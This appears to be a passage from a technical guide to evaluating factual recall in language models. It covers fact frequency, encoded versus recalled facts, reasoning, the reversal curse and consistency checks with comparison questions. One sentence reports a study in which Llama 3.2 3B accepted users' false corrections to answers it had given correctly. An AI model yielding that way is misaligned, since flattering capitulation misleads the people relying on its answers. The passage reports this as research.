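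When Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA down to SimpleQA Verified, they recorded how Gemini 2.5 Pro scored after each step. They used the F1 score, which combines accuracy and attempted accuracy:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{accuracy} \times \text{attempted accuracy}}{\text{accuracy} + \text{attempted accuracy}}$$

Gemini's score began at 55.1 and ended at 55.6. Removing duplicates, rebalancing the topics and dropping questions with conflicting sources brought it to 56.5. Allowing a range for numerical answers raised it to 58.4. Removing 73 questions that all the leading models in the filter answered correctly then lowered it to 55.6, which is about the drop expected if Gemini had answered all 73 correctly. Gemini's memory was the same throughout.

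Haas and colleagues also favoured hard questions at earlier steps. When several questions were too similar, they preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This can lower the scores of those models and related ones. Compared with SimpleQA, scores on SimpleQA Verified were 3.5 points lower for GPT-4o, 4.0 lower for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 lower for Claude Sonnet 4, but 2.9 higher for OpenAI's o4-mini. These differences fit that explanation, but the change in topics and answer types could also have contributed.

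Cheng and colleagues took more care over this problem in FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of the FACTS Leaderboard. Its 2,104 questions are all ones that five open-weight models failed. They filtered with open-weight models to avoid biasing the set against the commercial models they wanted to rank. This makes the set less suitable for comparing commercial models with open-weight ones, especially since a model built from one of the five may share its gaps.

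The same model can score very differently on the two sets. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 40% on SimpleQA Verified and 52% on FACTS Parametric, while GPT-5 mini's was 17% and 16%. The gap between the models was 23 points on the first set and 36 on the second. The sets differ in topics, filtering and grader, so nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of the change in the gap comes from fact frequency. To group either set's questions by fact frequency, a tester has to add frequency counts or proxies for them.

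### Evidence that frequency affects recall

Comparing models on equally frequent facts makes sense only if frequency affects recall. Kandpal and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence that it does. They used entity linking to find the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each question. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text this way took about three weeks. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

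The counts were noisy. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer still worked better than counting documents by one name. Among questions with fewer than five documents mentioning both, the number of documents mentioning only the subject, or only the answer, was no longer related to accuracy.

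This was a correlation, and questions about rare facts might be harder for other reasons. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with Natural Questions, a set built from Google searches. Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, and models that received the right paragraph showed the same pattern. So the questions about rare facts were not harder to understand, although finding an answer in a text is a different task from recalling it.

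As a more direct check, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, an open collection of web text. They took 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model was much less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Accuracy changed little on questions that had few, because the first model had already done poorly on them.

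This is causal evidence that the documents mattered, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a given number of extra documents would add, because the researchers removed all the documents for a fact at once. The deletion also removed about 30% of C4 and shortened training by the same proportion, so the second model was slightly worse in general.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled the number of exposures by inventing people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer, and including between 1 and 256 biographies of each person in the training text. Names and attributes were random, so the frequently repeated facts were no easier than the rare ones. When Lu and Zhang mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, a small model with about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Most of the rise from 20% to 80% recall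 came between about 10 and 100 exposures. This shows that exposure itself causes recall, at least for invented people and a model of this size. The thresholds may be quite different for models thousands of times larger.

Lu and Zhang also introduced a useful way to compare two such curves. Instead of asking how much more accurate one model is at a given frequency, they asked how many more exposures the other needs to reach the same recall. If one model reaches 50% recall after 20 exposures and another after 30, the exposure multiplier at that level is 1.5. They averaged over recall levels from 20% to 80%:

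$$m = 2^{\bar{\Delta}}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average difference between the two models in the base-2 logarithm of the exposures needed.

They used the multiplier to study training with 4-bit numbers, which needs less computing power than training with the usual 16-bit numbers. When trained on the web mixture, the two versions differed by only about 2% in how well they predicted unseen text. But the 4-bit version needed 1.52 times as many exposures to learn the same facts, or 1.30 times when both versions used 16-bit arithmetic during the test. Frequent facts dominate an average, so it can hide such a gap. In their set of biographies, the people with 256 biographies each made up a ninth of the population but supplied half of the text that stated facts.

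Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tracked how recall related to fact frequency during the training of OLMo-7B. They tested the model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many points in training, and measured frequency by co-occurrence counts in its training text. After 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, recall correlated only weakly with the logarithm of frequency. The correlation was 0.95 by 30,000 steps and 0.93 at 400,000 steps. English accuracy reached about 80% by 50,000 steps and hardly improved afterwards.

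Correlations this high apply to the share of correct answers among facts of similar frequency, but individual facts are much harder to predict. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated recalled facts from missed ones. In English, the best cutoff was 108 documents, which classified 82% of facts correctly. OLMo recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate.

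In other languages, OLMo recalled many facts that seemed too rare to recall. The best cutoff in Arabic was 3,485 documents, yet the model recalled 209 facts that fell below it. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer, in which the model learns a fact from English text and uses it in another language. They found that OLMo's internal representation of a question about a rare fact was closer to that of the English version when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. But many of the recalled facts involved relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, so OLMo may have guessed some of them correctly. The researchers did not alter the training text, and they note that establishing the causes would require an experiment that does.

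### Models trained on the same text

If two models were trained on different text, one may do better only because its text was better. Christoph and colleagues removed this difference by training eight models on the same 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They used four designs: GPT-2 and Llama, which are transformers (the standard design for language models), and two alternatives, xLSTM and Mamba2. Each design had a small version with about 200 million parameters and a medium one with about 400 million. They tested the models with BEAR and measured frequency with their sentence counts.

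They proposed two measures that depend less on a test's mix of facts than plain accuracy does. One is a weighted average of band accuracies, in which band $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = e^{-0.05\, l_i}$$

where $l_i$ is the lowest count in the band. A band that starts at 1 sentence has a weight of 0.95, one that starts at 8 has 0.67, and one that starts at 64 has only 0.04. Facts with a count of zero are left out. This is reweighting with a deliberate emphasis on rare facts.

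The other measure comes from a curve for the probability of a correct answer to a fact with count $x$:

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

$L_0$ stands for errors that no amount of exposure would remove, and $x_0$ for the difficulty of a fact the model has never seen stated. Both are the same for all eight models. Each model has its own $\alpha$, and a higher value means that accuracy rises faster with each exposure. The fit gave 0 for $L_0$ and 0.88 for $x_0$, so a model would be right 12% of the time with no exposure, through guessing or related facts. $\alpha$ ranged from 0.084 for the small GPT-2 to 0.120 for the medium Llama. At 10 exposures, the curve gives accuracies of 28% and 34% for these two models.

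To test the measures, Christoph and colleagues drew two sets of 1,000 facts, one mostly rare and one mostly frequent. Plain accuracy changed a lot between the sets, the weighted average changed less, and $\alpha$ changed least. This is good evidence that $\alpha$ is less sensitive to the mix of rare and frequent facts, but the curve fits frequent facts badly. It predicts only 67% accuracy for the small GPT-2 even at 100,000 exposures, while the model correctly answered 83% of the facts that had at least 1,024 exposures. In practice, $\alpha$ therefore mainly summarises performance on rarer facts.

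The main finding was that the models differed mostly on rare facts. The detailed results are less simple:

| Design | Facts with fewer than 1,024 sentences: small model | Medium model | Facts with 1,024 or more: small model | Medium model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% | 28.6% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% | 29.0% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 26.8% | 30.5% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

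Greater size helped consistently only on the rarer facts, where the medium model beat the small one in every design, by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points. On frequent facts, two medium models did better than their small versions and two did worse. The eight models' scores still varied more on frequent facts, with a range of 9 points compared with 6.5 on the rarer ones. Much of that wider range could be due to chance. The overall accuracies imply that only about 3% of BEAR's facts, roughly 240, were in the frequent group, so each score on that group has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points.

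Because the training text and settings were the same, differences between the models come from their design and size, or from chance in a single training run. The relationship with frequency is still a correlation, since the researchers used the existing counts in Wikipedia rather than varying them. They also tested no model larger than about 430 million parameters.

### Model size and topic frequency

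Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tried to predict recall in much larger models from model size and topic frequency. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from energy to school dropout prevention in rural areas. An automated service checked the resulting 8,913 references against online catalogues. The quality score, from 0 to 1, depended on whether a reference's details matched a real publication and whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Because the training text was mostly unavailable, they used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex as a proxy for the topic's frequency.

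For 16 models from four families, with known sizes between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives a quality of 0.35. With ten times as many works it gives 0.46, and with ten times as many parameters it gives 0.70.

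The curve accounted for 60% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic ($R^2 = 0.60$). Model size alone accounted for 42%, and topic frequency added 18 percentage points. Much of the rest came from other differences between models. Models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23.

The higher figures in the paper's abstract, 0.74 to 0.94 within individual families, come from a simpler calculation that relates each model's average quality to its size and ignores topics. Applying it to the published averages reproduces the 0.94 for the six Llama models and the 0.74 for the three Mistral models. Averaging over topics removes much of the variation, and a line through three points often fits well by chance. The same calculation gives 0.79 for all 16 models, so there is little sign that the relationship is tighter within families.

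It is also unclear what the topic count measures. A fact in this study is a reference, with its title, authors and year, but $S$ counts the works on a topic. OpenAlex had 1.2 million works on climate change, and that number doesn't show how often any one of them appeared in training. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that $S$ doesn't separate how often each fact appeared in training from how many facts there were to learn.

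The models also chose which references to list. For climate change, a model could pick the ten papers it remembered best out of more than a million. For school dropout prevention in rural areas, the search found 32 works, so ten references would be almost a third of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the highest-scoring model, got 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. A model with equally good memory for every paper could show a similar gap, just because the broad topic had more papers to choose from.

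Letting models choose which references to give also makes comparisons between them uneven. Among the references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. This supports the idea that larger models recall more obscure papers. Citation counts are also closer to fact frequency than topic counts are. But the two models were in effect tested on different papers, and the larger model's may have been harder to recall.

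One of the researchers co-founded the checking service and has a financial interest in it. The others tested the service without him. It agreed with human reviewers in 94% of cases and never accepted a fabricated reference, so the grading is probably not the study's main weakness. As Smith and colleagues state, the study is correlational. Newer models may differ in both size and training text. A stronger test would give every model the same list of papers, ask for details such as the year and journal, and compare papers with similar citation counts. To show that frequency is the cause, researchers would also have to vary how often those papers appear in the training text.

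## Checking whether a missed fact is absent or only hard to recall

A model that gives 1940 as the year the engineer Jonas Ebbrell died may have stored the right year, 1928, or may never have learned it. A tester could check by giving the model the start of an encyclopedia article about Ebbrell, cut off just before the year of death. If the model continues with 1928, and nothing in the excerpt reveals the year, it has probably stored the date. The date is then an encoded fact, meaning one the model can reproduce when given the text that originally preceded it.

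A model may answer a plain question wrongly because it never stored the fact or because it can't easily recall it. Fixing the first problem takes more training text, a larger model or a search tool. If the model has stored the fact, letting it reason before it answers may be enough.

### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues, in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test called WikiProfile around this distinction. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Its questions are as follows:

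| Questions | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 passage completion | The Wikipedia text, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| 1 question in context | The same text, followed by a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| 2 direct questions | Which bassist formed Love and Money with the others? (in two wordings) | Bobby Paterson |
| 2 reverse questions | Which band did Paterson form with them? (in two wordings) | Love and Money |
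| 4 multiple-choice questions | Each direct and reverse question with four options | As above |

The question in context is used because a chat model may continue an unfinished sentence sensibly without stating the fact. A direct question follows the order of the Wikipedia text, which mentions the band before the bassist, and a reverse question uses the opposite order.

Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts from a sample of 10,000 pages and wrote the questions, with instructions to avoid answers that a reader could guess from the passage. One example of a guessable answer in the instructions is "South Africa" as the missing words in a sentence about where the airline Airlink is based, because the sentence already mentions Johannesburg. An automated check using web search then removed facts whose questions had more than one possible answer.

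Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and drew eight responses to every question. The grade for a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct responses and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Partially correct and unattempted responses don't count. A model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5, which takes at least five correct responses when all eight are either correct or incorrect.

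The researchers then count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two passage questions, and as known only if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. They reason that one success is enough to show that the fact is in the parameters, while a model that reliably knows a fact should still answer correctly when the wording or direction of the question changes. The models always answer the passage questions without reasoning, since a model that reasons might work out an answer it had never stored. They answer the other questions both with and without reasoning.

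Combining the results gives five categories, which the researchers call knowledge profiles. GPT-5's facts divided like this:

| Profile | Passage questions | Direct and reverse questions | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Passed | Passed without reasoning | 61.6% |
| Recall with reasoning | Passed | Passed only with reasoning | 21.5% |
| Recall failure | Passed | Failed with and without reasoning | 12.2% |
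| Encoding failure | Failed | Failed with and without reasoning | 4.0% |
| Inference without encoding | Failed | Passed only with reasoning | 0.8% |

### Rare facts that GPT-5 had stored

GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts but could recall only 62% of them without reasoning. To compare rare and popular facts, Calderon and colleagues used the page views of each fact's source article as a proxy for popularity.

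| GPT-5 | Least-viewed fifth | Most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 90.7% | 98.4% |
| Directly recalled, among encoded facts | 52.9% | 77.8% |
| Recalled directly or with reasoning, among encoded facts | 79.3% | 93.8% |

The product of the first two rows is the share of facts that GPT-5 both encoded and directly recalled, which is about 48% for rare facts and 77% for popular ones. If GPT-5 had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, with its recall rate for rare facts unchanged, the 48% would have risen only to 52%. On these figures, most of the difference comes from recall. Studies such as the one by Kandpal and colleagues had shown that models answer questions about rare facts badly, and many people took this to mean that the models hadn't learned them.

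Smaller models fail to encode more facts. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed to encode 23%. Gemma 3's recall also improved with size, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more without necessarily getting better at recall. The smallest version directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest recalled 47%. Recall failures rose from 13% of all facts to 32%, but the largest version also had far more encoded facts that it could fail to recall.

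The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Developers have since released newer models, which may differ in how often they store a fact but fail to recall it.

### Weak points in the inference

The two rules almost guarantee some gap between encoding and knowledge. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and that its results on different questions are independent. It would pass at least one of two passage questions 99% of the time, but all four of the others only 66% of the time. This model's scores would be much like GPT-5's, even though it has no special difficulty with recall.

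The rules can also exaggerate the difference between rare and popular facts. Under the same assumption of independence, a model that passes 94% of questions about popular facts and 85% of questions about rare ones would be scored as knowing 78% of the popular facts and 52% of the rare ones, and as encoding 99.6% and 97.8%. A 9-point difference on single questions would become a 26-point gap in knowledge and a 2-point gap in encoding. Real results are not independent, especially for two wordings of one question, so this calculation overstates the effect. Still, part of the contrast in GPT-5's results must come from the scoring.

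GPT-5's results by direction give a better idea of what a user would experience. It passed both direct questions on 83.0% of encoded facts and both reverse questions on 74.0%, but all four on only about 65%. So it passed both direct questions on roughly half of the encoded facts counted as failures of direct recall. A user who asked only the direct questions about those facts would have received a correct answer most of the time. A fairer measure of the recall gap would compare the same direct question with and without the passage, under the same pass mark.

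The passage may also help a model guess. The text about Love and Money gives the city, the year and the names of the other three members. These details might help a model recall a name it has stored, which is the purpose of the test, but similar details in other passages might let it infer an answer it has never seen. Gemini's instructions exclude obvious cases, but a strong model may use clues that the filter missed.

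Two results suggest that guessing is not the main explanation. The smallest Gemma 3 model encoded only 14% of the facts, so most passages don't reveal the answer, at least to a small model. And when Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, which in practice requires all eight graded responses to be correct, GPT-5 still encoded about 91% of the facts. Random guesses would rarely be right all eight times, but a good inference could be, because the model might repeat it each time.

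*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) raises a related problem for people who use completion to test whether a particular document was in the training text. The problem matters less here, because if GPT-5 learned about Paterson from a music magazine instead of Wikipedia, it has still stored the fact.

A tester can estimate how often a model guesses correctly from such passages by writing similar ones about events after its training cutoff. The model can't have stored those facts, so its correct answers about them must be guesses.

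### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning here means writing intermediate text before the final answer. Developers train some models to do this, and users can get similar behaviour from others by asking them to think step by step. It is less obvious why this should help a model recall a bassist's name than why it helps with a long calculation, since recalling a name involves no steps to work through.

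By reasoning, GPT-5 recovered about 64% of the facts that it had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of such facts, compared with 5–20% of facts they had not encoded. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. For GPT-5, it added 26.4 points on rare encoded facts and 16.0 on popular ones, which cut the gap between them from 24.9 points to 14.5.

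Reasoning may help by making answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. If so, a model should more often give at least one correct answer but should not become more consistent. Calderon and colleagues found that the models trained to reason did become more consistent. The larger Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because of the prompt, were more likely to get at least one response right but less likely to get nearly all of them right. Greater variety may explain much of the gain for these models.

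The researchers conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model reach facts it has already stored. The higher recovery rate for encoded facts is consistent with this, but it could also arise if encoded facts were easier to work out. The comparison group is also small, since it contains only the 100 or so facts that GPT-5 failed to encode.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct experimental evidence about how this happens and identifies two mechanisms. First, writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers, which helps regardless of what the tokens mean. Second, writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to reach. A model trying to recall Paterson might first list the other members of the band. The related facts need to be true, and Gekhman and colleagues improved accuracy by favouring lines of reasoning without false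 statements.

How the model reasons also makes some difference. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added the words "think step-by-step" to questions for models that already reason by default. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this raised scores by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The same models gained nothing from the phrase on mathematics problems, which suggests that their training taught them to reason well about mathematics but less well when recalling facts. The gains in recall are small, though, compared with GPT-5's gain from reasoning at all.

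### Asking the question backwards

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues introduced the term "reversal curse" for a failure they found in models trained further on invented facts. Models that had learned statements of the form "A is B" often could not infer that B is A. This is partly because a sentence such as "Tilda Maravec designed the Orsel Bridge" trains a model to predict the bridge after the engineer's name but gives it no practice in predicting her name after the bridge's.

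GPT-5 shows a milder version of this on WikiProfile, with pass rates of 83.0% on direct questions and 74.0% on reverse ones. Reasoning raised these to 95.0% and 93.0%. When GPT-5 could choose among four options, it did better on reverse questions (90.7%) than on direct ones (86.0%). Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have stored the link in both directions and that the difficulty is in producing the answer.

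The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wrong options may not be equally tempting in the direct and reverse questions. The wrong options for the direct question about Love and Money include the band's guitarist and drummer. Those for the reverse question include Friends Again, which a model can rule out because the question already mentions it as the members' former band. Reverse questions can also contain different clues from direct ones. Many films have premiered at the Rome Film Festival, so a reverse question about one of them has to name the director as well.

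He and colleagues avoided these problems by asking about symmetric relations, such as marriage. If Diego Maradona is Raul Maradona's brother, then Raul is Diego's, so a yes-or-no question can put either name first and contain the same information. The model doesn't have to produce a name. They also tried up to six alternative names for each person or place, which gave up to 36 versions of a question in each order. They counted a fact as recognised in a given order if the model replied "yes" to any of those versions.

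He and colleagues used their counts from the Dolma training text to select 1,005 marriages between someone with at least 100,000 mentions and someone with at most 1,000. OLMo2-32B recognised 70.9% of them when the common name came first and 45.0% when the rare name did. The gap of 26 points fell to 18 when the rarer name had between 1,000 and 10,000 mentions, and to 9 when it had between 10,000 and 100,000. For 700 marriages in which both names were common, the order made no meaningful difference (66.6% and 67.3%).

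They checked whether such gaps could be due to chance with McNemar's test, which looks only at the marriages that the model recognised in one order and missed in the other. If order made no difference, about half of these would go each way, and a large value of

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(N_1 - N_2)^2}{N_1 + N_2}$$

means that the split is too uneven for chance to be a likely explanation, where $N_1$ is the number recognised only with the common name first and $N_2$ the number recognised only with the rare name first.

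The test does not establish why order affected the replies. He and colleagues suggest that writers usually put the better-known person first, so models see that order more often in training. They did not test this by changing the training text, and they scored only true relationships. If OLMo answers "yes" more readily when a sentence starts with a famous name, the same gap would appear even if order did not affect its recall of the marriage. Asking about false marriages in both orders would reveal this bias. The effect also varies by relation. For siblings in the rarest group, the rates for the two orders were 78.6% and 67.5%, but for places that share a border they were 14.7% and 14.1%.

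These results complicate the conclusion that models can recognise a fact equally well in both directions. OLMo did worse in one order even though the question included both names. GPT-5 is a stronger model and answered a different kind of question, so each finding may be right for the model concerned. Until someone runs both tests on the same facts and models, a tester should not assume that a recognition question removes the effect of direction.

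### Running the check on an ordinary test

Profiling a leading model on all of WikiProfile costs about $500, according to Calderon and colleagues, and leaving out the multiple-choice questions reduces the cost. A tester with an existing set of questions can do something simpler:

1. Ask each question several times without reasoning, and keep the plain accuracy on direct questions as the main score.
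2. Ask again with reasoning, and separately with the passage that leads up to the answer. Do this for all the questions, or a random sample of them, and not only for those the model missed.
3. Ask the reverse question if users are likely to need it, and report its score separately.
4. Add passages about events after the training cutoff, to estimate how often the model guesses from context.

Rechecking only the missed questions would exaggerate recovery. A model that answers a question correctly half the time can fail it in one run and pass it in the next by chance. Repeating the original question the same number of times shows how much of the apparent recovery is due to chance. McNemar's test is also useful because every question has two results, one with reasoning and one without.

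Each question should also start a new conversation. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied 46 cases in which the small model Llama 3.2 3B had answered a question correctly and then accepted a user's false correction. When asked again, the model was right in 16 cases with the whole conversation still in context, and in 42 when the conversation was replaced with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgement.

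If the model answers correctly with the passage but not without it, and rarely succeeds on the passages about later events, it has probably stored the fact. Reasoning is then worth trying before more training. If the model fails even with the passage, the fact is probably missing, although the model may have learned it from a text worded very differently. A document or a search tool is then a safer choice than more reasoning, since reasoning helped GPT-5 recover only about one in six of the facts it had not stored.

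## Using comparison questions to find inconsistent answers

A model that can recall two facts separately may still fail to use them together. A tester can check for this with comparison questions, such as which of two rivers is longer. A tester without an answer key can also use them to find wrong answers, because two contradictory answers can't both be right.

### The procedure

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model can compare three invented rivers, the Osk, the Tavel and the Brenn. The test has five steps:

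1. Ask for the length of each river. Suppose the model gives 310 km for the Osk, 240 km for the Tavel and 190 km for the Brenn.
2. Ask which is longer, the Osk or the Tavel.
3. Swap the names and ask which is longer, the Tavel or the Osk.
4. Ask which is shorter, again in both orders.
5. Do the same for the other two pairs, and check whether the three choices fit into a single ranking. If the model picks the Osk over the Tavel, the Tavel over the Brenn and the Brenn over the Osk, its choices form a cycle.

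The tester should ask each question in a separate conversation, because otherwise the model can copy its earlier answer. The value questions and the comparisons must use the same definitions. A city's population, for instance, can include or exclude its suburbs, and a model that uses one meaning for the value and the other for the comparison hasn't contradicted itself. The tester should drop pairs with equal values and pairs whose order good reference works disagree on. If the software picks tokens at random, the tester should ask each question several times, since a single contradiction may be due to chance.

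### What each contradiction proves

| Contradiction | What follows, if the true lengths differ |
|---|---|
| The model changes its choice when the tester swaps the names | Exactly one of the two choices is wrong |
| The model picks the same river as both longer and shorter | Exactly one of the two choices is wrong |
| The choice disagrees with the two separate values | Either the choice is wrong or at least one value is |
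| Three choices form a cycle | One or two of the three choices are wrong |

Swapping the names also gives an upper limit on accuracy. If a model changes its choice on 30 of 100 pairs, it is right exactly half the time on those 30. Even if it is always right on the other 70, its accuracy over both orders can't exceed 85%.

A cycle must contain an error. Suppose the Osk is the longest river and the Brenn the shortest. The cycle in step 5 then has one wrong choice, the Brenn over the Osk, and a cycle in the opposite direction would have two. All three choices can't be wrong, because reversing every correct choice ranks the rivers from shortest to longest, which is not a cycle.

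*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) makes the general argument for this kind of test as a way to find mistakes in answers that people can't easily check, such as forecasts and evaluations of chess positions. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which one.

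Counting cycles one by one is slow, but there is a shortcut. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula from the statisticians Kendall and Smith for a set of $n$ things in which the model has compared every pair:

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

Here $T$ is the number of cycles of three and $s_i$ is the number of comparisons that thing $i$ won. The first term counts all groups of three. In any group without a cycle, exactly one thing beats both of the others, so the sum counts the groups without cycles. Suppose a model compares five rivers, which win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. There are 10 groups of three, and the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8, so there are 2 cycles. Five rivers can produce at most 5 cycles. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by this maximum, or 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

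A low cycle rate can be misleading, because even a model that chose at random in every comparison would produce cycles in only 25% of groups of three. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 when the models judged the quality of long answers. A model's cycle rate on some items can also be higher than its average. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which had models compare summaries of the same document, Mistral Small produced cycles in 30.4% of groups on its worst document. Both studies concern quality, which may have no single correct ranking. Rivers have a correct ranking by length, so every cycle in comparisons of their lengths contains a mistake.

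Comparing every pair in a large set takes many questions. For example, 1,000 rivers make 499,500 pairs. Drawing groups of three at random and asking only the comparisons within each group takes fewer questions.

### What consistency does not prove

A model can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Suppose it ranks rivers by how famous they are and gives made-up lengths that follow the same ranking. Its choices would not depend on the order of the names or form a cycle, and they would match the lengths it gave. Pokharel and colleagues warn that their measure can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

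Ranking by fame can give badly wrong answers. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) gives the example of Hong Kong and Chongqing. People tend to pick Hong Kong as the larger city because it is better known, at least in the West, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. Psychologists call this shortcut the recognition heuristic. Chan and colleagues found that models use a similar shortcut early in training.

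The older way to measure consistency is to rephrase a question and see whether the answer changes. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form* (Hagström, Saynova et al., 2023) used an improved version of ParaRel, a 2021 test, with 21,830 facts and several wordings of each. A model might complete "Anne Redpath passed away in" with Edinburgh but "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with London. The paper measured consistency as the share of pairs of wordings that produced the same answer. Consistency rose only from 67% for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA to 71% for the 65-billion version, while accuracy on the standard wording rose from 67% to 75%. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

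Rephrasing a question tests whether a model can recall one fact from different wordings, while a comparison also requires it to combine two facts. Different answers to a rephrased question are harder to interpret because both may be wrong, or both may be acceptable, as when a model gives someone's birthplace as Glasgow in one reply and Scotland in another. A model can also answer consistently without recalling anything if the question contains a clue to the answer. Hagström and colleagues mention the Nokia N9, where a model can guess the manufacturer from the name.

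### Three scores from the same pairs

If the tester has an answer key, the same pairs of questions give three scores:

- Numerical accuracy is the share of pairs that the model's separate values put in the right order. The values themselves don't have to be exact. If the Osk is really 350 km long and the Tavel 200 km, values of 310 and 240 km still count as correct.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparison questions that the model answers correctly.
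- Internal consistency, as before, is the share of comparisons that agree with the model's own values.

In this invented example, a tester asks about 100 pairs, with one comparison question for each:

| | Choice right | Choice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in the right order | 62 | 23 | 85 |
| Values in the wrong order | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Numerical accuracy is 85% and pairwise accuracy is 70%. The numerical values and the choice agree when both are right or both are wrong, so internal consistency is 62 + 7 = 69%. The model would have answered 15 more comparisons correctly if it had always chosen according to its own numerical values.

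A score of 69% is only weak evidence that the model usually bases its choices on its values. If the choices had nothing to do with the values, the two would still agree about 64% of the time, because each is usually right (0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.64). Testers should therefore report this chance level along with all three scores.

### Models that contradict their own numbers

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, ran this test on a large scale. They took ten numerical attributes from Wikidata:

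- the atomic numbers of chemical elements
- the heights of buildings
- the populations of cities
- the populations of countries
- the elevations of mountains
- the hotness of chili peppers
- people's social media followers
- the lengths of rivers
- the seating capacities of stadiums
- the enrolments of universities

For each attribute, they used up to 1,000 of the most popular examples, measured by page views. They paired each example with one random partner from the lower-valued half of the list and another from the higher-valued half, which produced a mix of easy and hard comparisons.

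The researchers used twelve prompts for each pair. They asked for the larger value in three wordings and the smaller value in three others, each with the names in both orders. They also asked for each value individually in three wordings and kept the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. The ten models tested were open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

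Every model's numerical accuracy was clearly higher than its pairwise accuracy. The smallest models did barely better than chance on comparisons, even though the numerical values they gave often implied the right answer.

Some details of the scoring favoured the value questions over the comparison questions. If a reply contained several numbers, the software used the one closest to the truth. The researchers kept only the most probable of three values for each thing, but counted all twelve choices separately. For cities, the value questions asked for the population including the metropolitan area, while the comparison questions asked only which city had the larger population. The true gap between what the models knew and what they chose is therefore probably smaller than reported. But these details can't explain why the same model changed its choice when the names swapped places.

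### Separating fame, order, word association and knowledge

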